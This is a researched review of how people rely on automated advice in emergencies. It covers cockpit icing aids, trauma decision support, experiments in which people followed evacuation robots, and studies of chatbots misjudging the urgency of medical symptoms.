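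Bragg's team was developing a system that would use a neural network to work out how ice was affecting an aircraft. To find out how pilots would use its advice, Sarter and Schroeder put 27 commercial pilots in a moving simulator. Each flew 20 approaches to a runway: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with none. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do about it. The researchers controlled the advice and made it wrong 30% of the time, so the experiment did not test the neural network.

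| Advice | How often pilots stalled |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Right | 18% |
| Wrong | 89% |

Wrong advice was far worse than none, probably because it led pilots to use the wrong recovery. With advice that was right 70% of the time, these figures imply that pilots with an aid stalled in about 39% of cases overall (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), more often than pilots without one. The aid would have needed to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to do as well with it as without it, assuming they responded to right and wrong advice as before. This estimate is rough because Bragg and colleagues don't give separate stall rates for the two displays.

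Both displays helped pilots when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Sarter and Schroeder found that the displays' errors did more harm with the command display, and also in unfamiliar icing conditions, where pilots most need help and are least able to check it.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk fields, including medicine, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. No aid is perfectly reliable, so taken literally this would rule out nearly every command display, including TCAS. Bragg and colleagues draw on the same experiment to make a more practical suggestion, which is to use command displays for urgent problems and status displays where a wrong action would be very serious or there is time to think. The choice is still unclear in the case they studied, because a stall close to the ground is urgent and the wrong response to it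 can be fatal.

### Twelve injured children

Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 doctors and other emergency care providers from six US health systems. The participants listened to 12 scripted cases adapted from the records of injured children treated at one hospital. The researchers chose difficult cases, in which a statistical model had rated the child's need for a blood transfusion or brain surgery as borderline.

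In each case, a voice recording of about a minute and a half gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide which treatments the child needed. The researchers scored only the decisions about blood transfusion and brain surgery.

Each participant worked through three cases without AI. For another three, a screen collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted anything abnormal. For the remaining six, the screen also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation on each of the two treatments once the recording ended. The AI was simulated, and the researchers designed nine of each participant's 12 recommendations to be right and three to be wrong, an accuracy of 75%. Participants knew the system could make mistakes but not how often.

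Digital Watch's *AI shows promise in supporting emergency medical decisions* gives the overall results:

| Support | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 55.8% |
| Information only | 56.3% |
| Information and recommendations | 64.4% |

The improvement from information and recommendations over no AI was statistically significant (P = .01). The two kinds of AI support did not differ significantly from each other (P = .15), so the experiment doesn't establish that instructions work better than facts. Participants took about the same time to decide in all three conditions.

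### Advice that arrived after the decision

Participants often decided early. They gave about half of their first answers before hearing any findings from the hospital examination beyond the vital signs. By the time a recommendation appeared, some had already moved on to the next case.

| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Saw it and decided correctly | 132 | 36 |
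| Saw it and decided wrongly | 69 | 34 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| All decisions | 306 | 102 |

Wrong recommendations misled few people. Participants made 34 wrong decisions after receiving one. In 26 of these, they had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation. In two, they switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and in six, they gave their first answer after seeing the recommendation.

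The counts also give rough versions of the two rates that Schemmer and colleagues used to measure appropriate reliance. When participants had chosen the right answer and then saw a wrong recommendation, they kept their answer in 29 of 31 cases (94%). When they had chosen the wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched in only 15 of about 66 cases (23%). These professionals were much better at resisting bad advice than the online workers who judged hotel reviews, but no better at accepting good advice. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have answered 75% of cases correctly.

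The recommendations probably explain only part of the improvement. Participants changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing a recommendation in just 16 of 408 decisions, or about 4%, and they also made some changes in the other direction. The recommendations may have helped some of those who waited for them before answering. But the answers that participants settled on while the recording was still playing were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations, compared with 55% in the cases with information only. The recommendations hadn't appeared yet, so they can't have directly caused that difference. Participants may have listened more carefully when they expected a recommendation, or the difference may be partly chance. The sample was small, as one of the researchers acknowledges in Drexel University's *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*

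Participants disagreed about whether the recommendations were useful. Eighteen said they considered them and 12 said they ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even when it was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A surgeon who didn't trust the system objected that nobody had explained how it was trained. A more junior surgeon worried that they might be afraid to contradict it in a real emergency, an effect that an anonymous online experiment can't test.

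They had fewer concerns about the information display, which one of them called "pretty objective". Mastrianni and colleagues warn that people may be less critical of a display that seems objective, although a summary can also mislead by emphasising the wrong finding or leaving one out. Their display didn't show which findings were still missing.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Information alone helped the pilots but made no significant difference in the trauma cases, perhaps because the two experiments gave people different kinds of facts. The icing status display provided a diagnosis that pilots couldn't easily make for themselves, although it was sometimes wrong. A trained pilot who learns that there is ice on the tailplane has most of what they need to choose a response. The trauma display mostly repeated what participants had just heard, and a doctor who sees a list of abnormal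 vital signs still has to decide whether a borderline case needs blood.

The advice in the trauma experiment was also better relative to what people could do alone. Participants without AI were right 55.8% of the time and the recommendations were right 75% of the time, so people had a lot to gain from following them. Pilots without an aid avoided a stall 70% of the time, and the aid that other pilots used identified the icing correctly 70% of the time. Those are different tasks, but pilots clearly had less to gain from the icing aid.

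The pilots also had less chance to check the advice. The simulator reproduced the shaking that ice can cause, but a pilot had to interpret it while flying an approach, perhaps seconds from a stall. The trauma participants had heard the whole case before any recommendation appeared. Most had already formed an opinion by then, and a wrong recommendation had less influence on the group.

None of this makes wrong instructions any safer. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* compared the two forms of advice more directly by asking clinicians and people without clinical training whether to send the police to a mental health emergency. When a biased AI recommended calling the police, both groups tended to comply. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased. Flags from an unbiased model still had some influence on clinicians'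 decisions.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Designers can also try to protect people's judgement by asking them to answer before they see the advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made people less likely to accept AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. The trauma results are consistent with this, as participants who had already answered seldom changed their minds. But participants chose when to answer, so we can't tell from the experiment what would have happened if they had seen the recommendation first.

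People under time pressure tend to stick with the first answer they have, which may be the AI's or their own. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments on this. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw an AI prediction at the start and were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people made their own decision first and were more willing to accept the AI's recommendation when they had more time.

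*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing people AI advice straight away with asking for their own answer first. When people were short of time, those who saw the advice straight away decided faster and were just as accurate. However, the participants in all three experiments were not experts in the tasks, and a trained responder's first judgement may be more worth protecting from the influence of the advice.

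Experienced responders, like Klein's fire commanders, often form a judgement before any advice arrives, whatever the system's designer intends. A system that waits for complete information may advise too late to change anything, while one that advises early has less to go on and will make more mistakes. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that software could instead estimate how likely a missing result, such as a brain scan, is to change the recommendation, and how long the result would take to get. This would help a doctor decide whether to wait, but they haven't tested the idea.

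### Showing how sure the system is

A system can also show its confidence in each piece of advice, so that people know when to be careful. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots and an icing aid. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

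McGuirl and Sarter found that the pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls, judged the aid's accuracy better, and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. Being ready to reverse is especially useful when the two possible responses are nearly opposite, because the pilot may still recover from bad advice. But both groups had the aid, so the comparison doesn't show whether pilots with updates did better than they would have without any aid.

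People don't always use confidence information, though. The Swedish ambulance dispatchers largely ignored it. One possible reason is that dispatchers may never find out which patient was sicker, while a pilot quickly feels whether a response is working. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe tested cockpit alerts with different numbers of warning levels on student pilots, and they also treat the benefit of graded alerts as unsettled.

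A probability can also be hard to turn into a decision. When Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed nine emergency physicians about possible designs, some preferred an explicit recommendation to a risk level. One said that if the system showed "medium risk", they would still want to know whether it was recommending the treatment. In a separate survey of 19 physicians, 15 wanted to see the patient's probability of needing treatment, but only three wanted to know how well the model performed. Without knowing the model's performance, physicians would have little basis for deciding how much weight to give the probability.

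## A robot guide in a simulated fire

Unlike pilots and doctors, who can compare a machine's advice with their own training, visitors to an unfamiliar building have little to compare it with except their memory of the way in. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether such visitors would follow a robot out of a simulated fire. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it lose its way a few minutes earlier.

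### Smoke in the hallway

In the experiment reported in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side to a conference room to read an article and fill in a survey. The volunteers were mostly students, and the researchers didn't tell them there would be an emergency. A hidden researcher steered the robot, so the experiment tested how people respond to a machine that seems to act by itself, not how well AI can find an exit.

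The robot led 13 people straight to the room, but with the other 13 it first entered the wrong room and circled twice. Once each volunteer was inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door to find the robot lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Nobody left through the nearby doorway they had come in by, though it had exit signs.

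The researchers then tested three more kinds of robot failure with smaller groups. Alan Wagner, one of the team, gives the group sizes in his slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. Computerworld reported how people responded to the robot that had broken down, and Gizmodo reported how they responded to the one that pointed to a dark room.

| What the robot did | People | Response |
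|---|---|---|
| Led them straight to the room, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | All followed |
| Got lost on the way, then pointed to the back exit | 13 | All followed |
| Broke down on the way, as an experimenter told them | 5 | All followed |
| Was immobilised | 5 | All followed or stood by it |
| Pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture | 6 | Two went in, two stood by the robot, two left by the marked exit |

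*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who saw the robot fail in some way followed it or stood by it. The two exceptions both left by the marked exit in the dark-room test, so we can infer that everyone who saw the immobilised robot followed it or stood by it.

The dark-room test is the most worrying because it is the only one in which the advice was plainly wrong. Two of the six participants squeezed past a couch to get into the room, and two waited beside the robot until the researchers came for them. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again. With so few participants, the share of people who would fail to leave safely could be anywhere from 22% to 96%, by a standard calculation.

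### What participants said

Most participants said they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would program it to lead people astray. Wagner and colleagues report that most had recognised its earlier mistakes. Some dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Others had seen and smelled the smoke but didn't feel in immediate danger.

When the researchers asked about trust, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this trust afterwards from the fact that they had followed the robot. Many had focused almost entirely on the robot and never noticed the exit sign. They knew of only one route, so they can't have weighed the robot against the sign.

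### Why a mistake mattered more online

The result surprised the researchers because people in their online studies had lost trust in a robot after a single mistake. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), paid online workers had to find their way out of two virtual mazes and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. Those whose robot guided them badly in the first maze reported 53% less trust in it.

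According to Wagner and colleagues, one failure by the robot cut the number of workers who chose it again by 50% when they had to escape within 30 seconds for their character to survive, but by only 30% when they were playing for a cash bonus. Some workers no longer trusted the robot but thought a bad guide was better than none.

The researchers had based the real-building experiment on another of their online studies. In that study, a virtual robot got lost on the way to a meeting room, then offered to lead the way out when an emergency began. People were again much less willing to follow the robot after it made a mistake, so the type of mistake doesn't explain the different result in the real building.

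The way the researchers presented the choice may explain more. Online, they asked people whether they wanted the robot's help, which reminded them that they could refuse. In the building, people came upon the robot pointing in the smoke, and nobody asked whether they wanted its help. This explanation fits well with how few people noticed the exit sign.

Wagner and colleagues also suggest that stress makes people passive and narrows their attention to the most obvious route. Stress can't be the whole explanation, because people who found the emergency unrealistic followed the robot too. A robot's physical presence may also matter. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction by video. No experiment has yet tested these explanations against each other.

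The online studies also showed how easily a robot can regain people's trust. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), a virtual robot apologised for its mistake or promised to do better. Wagner's slides indicate that such messages worked much better during the emergency than straight after the mistake. This is a little alarming, since an apology doesn't make a robot any better at finding exits. A message such as "The other exit is blocked" at least gives people a reason that might be true.

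### What the experiment can't show

The small sample limits the main result less than it limits the comparison between people who had seen the robot get lost and those who hadn't. All 26 participants followed the robot, so the true share of people who would refuse is unlikely to be above about 13%. For the 13 who had seen it get lost, the upper limit is about 25%. Most people who had seen the robot get lost would therefore probably still follow it, but its earlier mistakes might put off a substantial minority.

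A more serious problem is that the participants had good reasons, unrelated to fire, to follow the robot. The researchers had asked them to follow it and, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, had told them that they were testing its ability to guide people. The researchers suggested that participants may have followed it out of politeness, or because they thought they had to to complete the study. They also wondered whether young students are unusually trusting of technology. The participants were in a university building, where they could expect to be safe, and according to Wagner's slides, they gave the emergency low scores for realism. The robot was also labelled as built for exactly this job.

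It also isn't clear that the 26 people made a mistake. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, and the robot was pointing to a real exit. As Gizmodo noted, they may have assumed that the robot was directing them away from the fire. "Overreliance" therefore describes the dark-room test better than the main experiment. Every group had a robot, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen the back exit without one.

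Wagner and colleagues describe a study by other researchers that partly answers the objection about deference to experimenters. A robot went to the locked door of a student dormitory and asked to be let in. The people it approached didn't know they were in an experiment. Groups let it in about 70% of the time, and individuals did so about 80% of the time when it appeared to be delivering food. Fifteen people suspected that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them still let it in. People evidently comply with robots outside the laboratory too, although holding a door open is a much smaller decision than choosing a way out of a fire.

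### Robots against crowds

A larger experiment has since confirmed that people will follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm during what 112 people thought was an ordinary robot experiment. Of these, 95.28% followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. People got out faster when several robots guided them, though they took just as long to start leaving. This largely resolves the worry about sample size, but these participants, too, had come to take part in research with a robot.

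Compliance is sometimes lower. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes another team's simulated evacuation in which only about 12% of people followed a physical robot.

Other people may be one reason for such a low figure. Nayyar and Wagner, in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, tested this online with 480 people, who had 40 seconds to leave a virtual office. Some had a robot that led them all the way to an exit, while others saw a stationary robot that pointed to the next robot along the route. In half of the tests, a crowd ran in the opposite direction.

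| Share who followed the robot | No crowd | Crowd going the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot leads, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Robots point, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots point, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

When the robot led the way and there was no crowd, 75% of people followed it if it had made no earlier mistake, and 60% if it had. With about 60 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. When there was a crowd, an earlier mistake reduced the share from 45% to 12%. A mistake seems to make people less willing to follow a robot mainly when they have someone else to follow. In the 2016 experiment, each participant was alone with the robot.

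The crowd was no better a guide than the robot, because the two exits were equally far away and people couldn't see either from where they started. In real fires, following other people can be deadly, because evacuees tend to leave by the door they came in through and get stuck there. Wagner's slides give the example of the 2003 Station nightclub fire, in which 100 people died. A robot that sent even some of a crowd to another exit could save lives, but only if people were willing to follow it. Explanations may help. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow a robot against a crowd when it explained its directions.

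Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality experiment to deal with the problem of deference. Participants first practise exploring a building on their own, and the robot tells them they can use any exit they see. In a second building, an attacker starts shooting and the robot tries to lead them past nearby exits towards the danger. For a comparison group, the robot switches off, which shows what people do without its advice. The researchers say that people behave much as they did in earlier real-world studies, but they give no figures in their description of the method.

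Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026), in *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, argue that legal liability and the risk of overtrust largely rule out using robots as guides, and that robots should instead keep out of people's way. They had 56 people escape one at a time along a virtual hotel corridor with four robots in it. The participants much preferred robots that pulled over to the side, or into a niche where there was one, to robots that stopped where they were. They least liked robots that drove down the middle towards the exit. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people follow a guide robot.

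### What a visitor can check

People who don't know a building can't tell whether a robot has chosen the best route, but they can quickly rule out some bad ones by checking whether the route leads away from the smoke and has a door or an exit sign along it. A dark room with a couch in the doorway fails this check. They also know the way they came in. If that route is close and clear of smoke, they hardly need the robot. If it is full of smoke, following the robot is probably the better choice, even if the robot got lost earlier.

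Knowing what to do is harder when a robot contradicts an exit sign. The robot might be able to show that the exit is blocked or that the fire is on that side of the building, which a sign can't do. But Wagner warns that a robot with an old map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists, and thinks evacuation robots would need testing every year. Visitors can't know whether anyone has tested the robot, so the building's owner has to take most of the responsibility.

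In the 2016 paper, the researchers concluded that such robots must either work perfectly or clearly show when they are malfunctioning. The second option is more realistic, but it works only for faults that the robot or a human supervisor can detect.

Exit signs could help more than they did in the experiment, where they were clearly visible but many people watched the robot instead. Placing a sign directly behind the robot, or having the robot point to the sign, would at least put both in view.

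A short drill could help in a different way. Someone who has already walked to a second exit knows a route before the robot offers one, and can notice if the two conflict. Seeing the robot point the wrong way during the drill might also help, since people who have only seen it get lost on the way to a meeting may not conclude that it could also be wrong about the exit. The students who ran a simulated life-support system similarly learned to distrust only the function that had failed in training. These ideas are reasonable, but none of the experiments described here tested whether a drill or a better-placed sign makes people less likely to follow a robot into a dead end.

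## Chatbots advising the public on whether to seek emergency care

Someone at home with a bad headache has only the symptoms to go on, and may not know which of them matter. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about their health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that about seven in ten of ChatGPT's health conversations happen outside normal clinic hours. For many users, the alternative is therefore to wait until morning or go to an emergency department.

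The most dangerous mistake a chatbot can make here is *under-triage*, rating a case as less urgent than it is. Two studies from February 2026 suggested that the risk was serious. An Oxford trial found that people got far less information from chatbots than the chatbots could provide. A test at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, found that OpenAI's health service under-triaged about half of its emergency cases. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and later research has complicated the Mount Sinai result.

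### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people in the UK using ten scenarios that doctors had helped to write, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, as if it were happening to them at home. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

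| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure.

In an emergency, choosing the right course of action matters more than identifying the illness, because a patient can go to hospital without knowing what the illness is. The models working alone got the course of action wrong in nearly 44% of cases, and people using them did only about 12 percentage points worse. Someone who gave the model every detail and followed its advice exactly would still often have made the wrong choice. Most of the news coverage was about identifying the illness, where people using the models scored 60 points lower than the models alone.

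All three models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current chatbots perform. People's difficulty in describing their symptoms may not have changed as much. But the participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might mention it sooner than someone who has only read about it, or might be too frightened to type clearly.

### Where the information was lost

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports three problems in the transcripts: participants often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, small differences in wording produced very different answers, and replies often mixed good and bad advice, which people found hard to tell apart.

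*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that two participants described the same life-threatening condition to a chatbot and got different advice. One said it was the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot told them to go straight to the emergency room. The other left that out, and the chatbot recommended taking aspirin and staying at home. Bean and colleagues also saw answers change when someone mentioned that a headache had started "suddenly" or that they had just come back from Saudi Arabia.

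A chatbot should respond to details like these, because a headache that starts suddenly is more likely to be dangerous and recent travel changes which infections are likely. But the advice depended on whether the participant happened to mention them, whereas a doctor would have asked about them.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots diagnose people with real symptoms more accurately when they ask follow-up questions. Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions and were on average about 28% more accurate, measured by how often the right diagnosis was among their top five suggestions. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions that used questions from a standard medical list and those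 that chose their own.

This is good evidence that asking questions helps, though the researchers could check the chatbot's diagnosis for only the 1,228 participants who reported one from a clinician. The evidence also concerns diagnosis rather than urgency. A list of possible diagnoses that includes both heartburn and a heart attack can count as accurate and still leave the user unsure whether to call an ambulance.

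Missing information seems to affect urgency ratings as well. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on patient triage. The models were right 66.9% of the time when they had enough information and 33.5% of the time when they didn't, although the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

### An app that interviews the user

Some symptom checkers already work by asking users a series of questions. A randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, compared ChatGPT with one such app, Ada. Participants judged how urgent a case was before and after consulting either Ada or ChatGPT.

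| Correct judgements | Before and after Ada | Before and after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% → 64.5% | 54.8% → 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% → 81.8% | 68.2% → 90.9% |
| Cases suitable for care at home | 13.1% → 36.9% | 16.3% → 8.1% |

Ada helped people overall, unlike ChatGPT, but its clearest benefit was in cases where they could safely stay at home. People recognised more emergencies after using either tool, though neither gain was statistically significant. ChatGPT seems to have made people generally more cautious, which lowers their score on minor cases but may help in an emergency.

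Participants made more errors by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. When they began with the wrong answer and Ada was right, they switched in 63 of 170 cases (37%) and missed the other 107 chances to correct a mistake. When they began with the right answer and Ada was wrong, they kept it in 21 of 29 cases (72%) and gave it up in eight. The online workers who judged hotel reviews had similar rates.

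### Testing ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for a limited group of users on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it two days later for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had given an opinion, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This gave 16 combinations for each of the 60 versions, or 960 responses.

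For each case, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already decided which levels were right.

ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). The 64 responses covered just two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). A supplementary test covered four textbook emergencies.

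| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

The asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. If the textbook emergencies are included, the under-triage rate falls from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Both figures depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is a good estimate of how often the service missed emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health reliably recognised emergencies with well-known warning signs but did badly on the asthma attack, where the danger lay in how the patient's condition was developing.

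Its explanations sometimes contradicted its advice. In the asthma case with test results, it described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing, but then discounted it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences". A reader could notice the contradiction only by reading past the recommendation and knowing that the carbon dioxide mattered.

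Test results raised the overall share of correct answers from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly by stopping ChatGPT Health from recommending unnecessary appointments, but they didn't help in the emergencies. In some of the ketoacidosis responses, ChatGPT Health treated normal readings elsewhere in the blood test as reassuring. Four of the five ketoacidosis failures involved Black patients. Race had no significant effect across the whole study, but the sample was too small to rule out an important one.

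ChatGPT Health also recommended a doctor's visit in 83 of 128 cases that needed only care at home, though it never recommended going to the emergency department in those cases.

### Relatives' reassurance and suicide alerts

Comments such as "my friend said it's nothing serious" influenced the advice. In borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two levels of urgency, the recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when someone else's opinion was included and 3.3% of the time when it wasn't. Some of these opinions were alarming rather than reassuring, and only slightly more than half of the changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the recommendations stayed within the range that the physicians considered acceptable, and the effect wasn't significant in clear-cut cases. Still, leaving out a friend's or relative's opinion when describing symptoms does no harm.

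The suicide alerts were less predictable. ChatGPT Health was supposed to show a banner linking to 988, the US suicide and crisis line, when someone described suicidal thoughts. The researchers wrote seven such scenarios, each in two versions, and the banner appeared in only four of the 14. For one patient who had thought about an overdose, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

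The banner also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who did. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". Seven scenarios are too few to establish a general pattern, but a safeguard that disappears when someone pastes in normal blood test results is clearly faulty. The written advice was better than the banner. Even when the banner did not appear, ChatGPT Health told the patient who had thought about an overdose to see someone within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had rated as acceptable.

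### OpenAI's reply and a partial replication

OpenAI objected to how the researchers tested ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company said that it designed the service for conversations with follow-up questions, whereas the researchers made it choose a level after a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, lenient, because real users leave things out. Both points are reasonable, since a real user gives the chatbot less information at first, but the chatbot can ask for more.

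Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format matters, first by writing their own versions of some of the cases. On an asthma attack, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in prose. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 0 and 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In an early version of the paper, the researchers argued from results like these that natural conversation corrects a chatbot's triage errors.

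The researchers withdrew that general claim after running the original 60 scenarios through six models. In the four scenarios behind the 52% figure, prose answers did worse than letters:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 50% |
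| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A single letter | 21% |

The 50% figure is less alarming than it looks. In the prose answers to the rewritten cases, the models typically told the patient to see someone the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or the symptoms returned. The scale had no level for "today", so the language models that scored the answers counted this as care within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 rewritten scenarios, 60% of the prose answers made emergency care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test stopped after one message, so the patient couldn't reply.

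This largely supports OpenAI's complaint about the format. But conditional advice leaves the patient to take a reading, interpret it and act on it, perhaps alone at night and short of breath. The Oxford participants had trouble telling good advice from bad even though they were not ill.

The format can't fully explain the difference in advice. When the six models received the asthma case with test results and the original instructions, they chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, whereas ChatGPT Health had chosen care within 24 to 48 hours for the same message. Without the test results, the six models chose the emergency department in only 4 of 12 runs. Physicians disagree about whether the other eight answers were failures. The Mount Sinai physicians rated the case as an emergency, but a physician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought less urgent care was defensible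 for a patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler.

### Results with newer models

Some later results are more encouraging. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 15 chatbots, nearly all released between March 2025 and March 2026, on 112 psychiatric cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours, which was one level too low. Of all their mistakes, 97% overstated the urgency. They correctly rated only about 20% of the cases that needed attention within a week.

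The failures resembled the asthma case. The chatbots often recognised that a patient was deteriorating badly, but chose a lower level because the patient lacked a classic sign of an emergency, such as active suicidal intent. They stated high confidence in all 23 missed emergencies, so their confidence gave no warning of the errors. Weilnhammer and colleagues also made the task easier than real life, because each message contained every relevant fact and was typically more than 500 words long. Few people in a crisis would write anything like that.

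General-purpose chatbots also did well in a small comparison with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the UK's non-emergency health service. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital. The NHS checker, which follows fixed rules, missed a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure, although it arranged a call with a nurse. Five cases are too few to show which is safer, and most were textbook emergencies like those ChatGPT Health also caught.

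OpenAI has changed its models since both February studies. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians compared answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, with those from older models and other physicians. They found that the new model less often missed a warning sign or failed to ask for information it needed. This addresses both problems, but OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and a model can improve on its predecessors and still miss too many emergencies. In July, OpenAI opened its health service to adults across the US with newer models, and warned that it could still make mistakes. Nobody appears to have repeated the Mount Sinai test on the service.

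All these results call for caution because, in the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients could have predicted the problems real people had with the chatbots. The tests of newer models on urgency also used written cases, so they measure the advice but not what people would do with it.

### What prior knowledge changes

In the Oxford trial, much of the models' knowledge never reached the users. In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health was given the relevant facts and still gave advice that the physicians considered unsafe. A better description would have helped many of the Oxford participants, but the patient with asthma needed a model with better judgement. Such a model would help someone who forgets to mention a sudden headache only if it asked about it. In ordinary use, both problems can occur in the same conversation.

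Knowing which details matter helps people describe their symptoms. Those who know that the speed of onset matters, for example, will mention it unprompted. It also helps to report recent travel, existing illnesses, and whether the problem is getting worse. Nadkarni told Riddle that ChatGPT Health had trouble with cases involving an "element of time", so users might do well to describe how their symptoms have changed over the past few hours as well as how they feel now.

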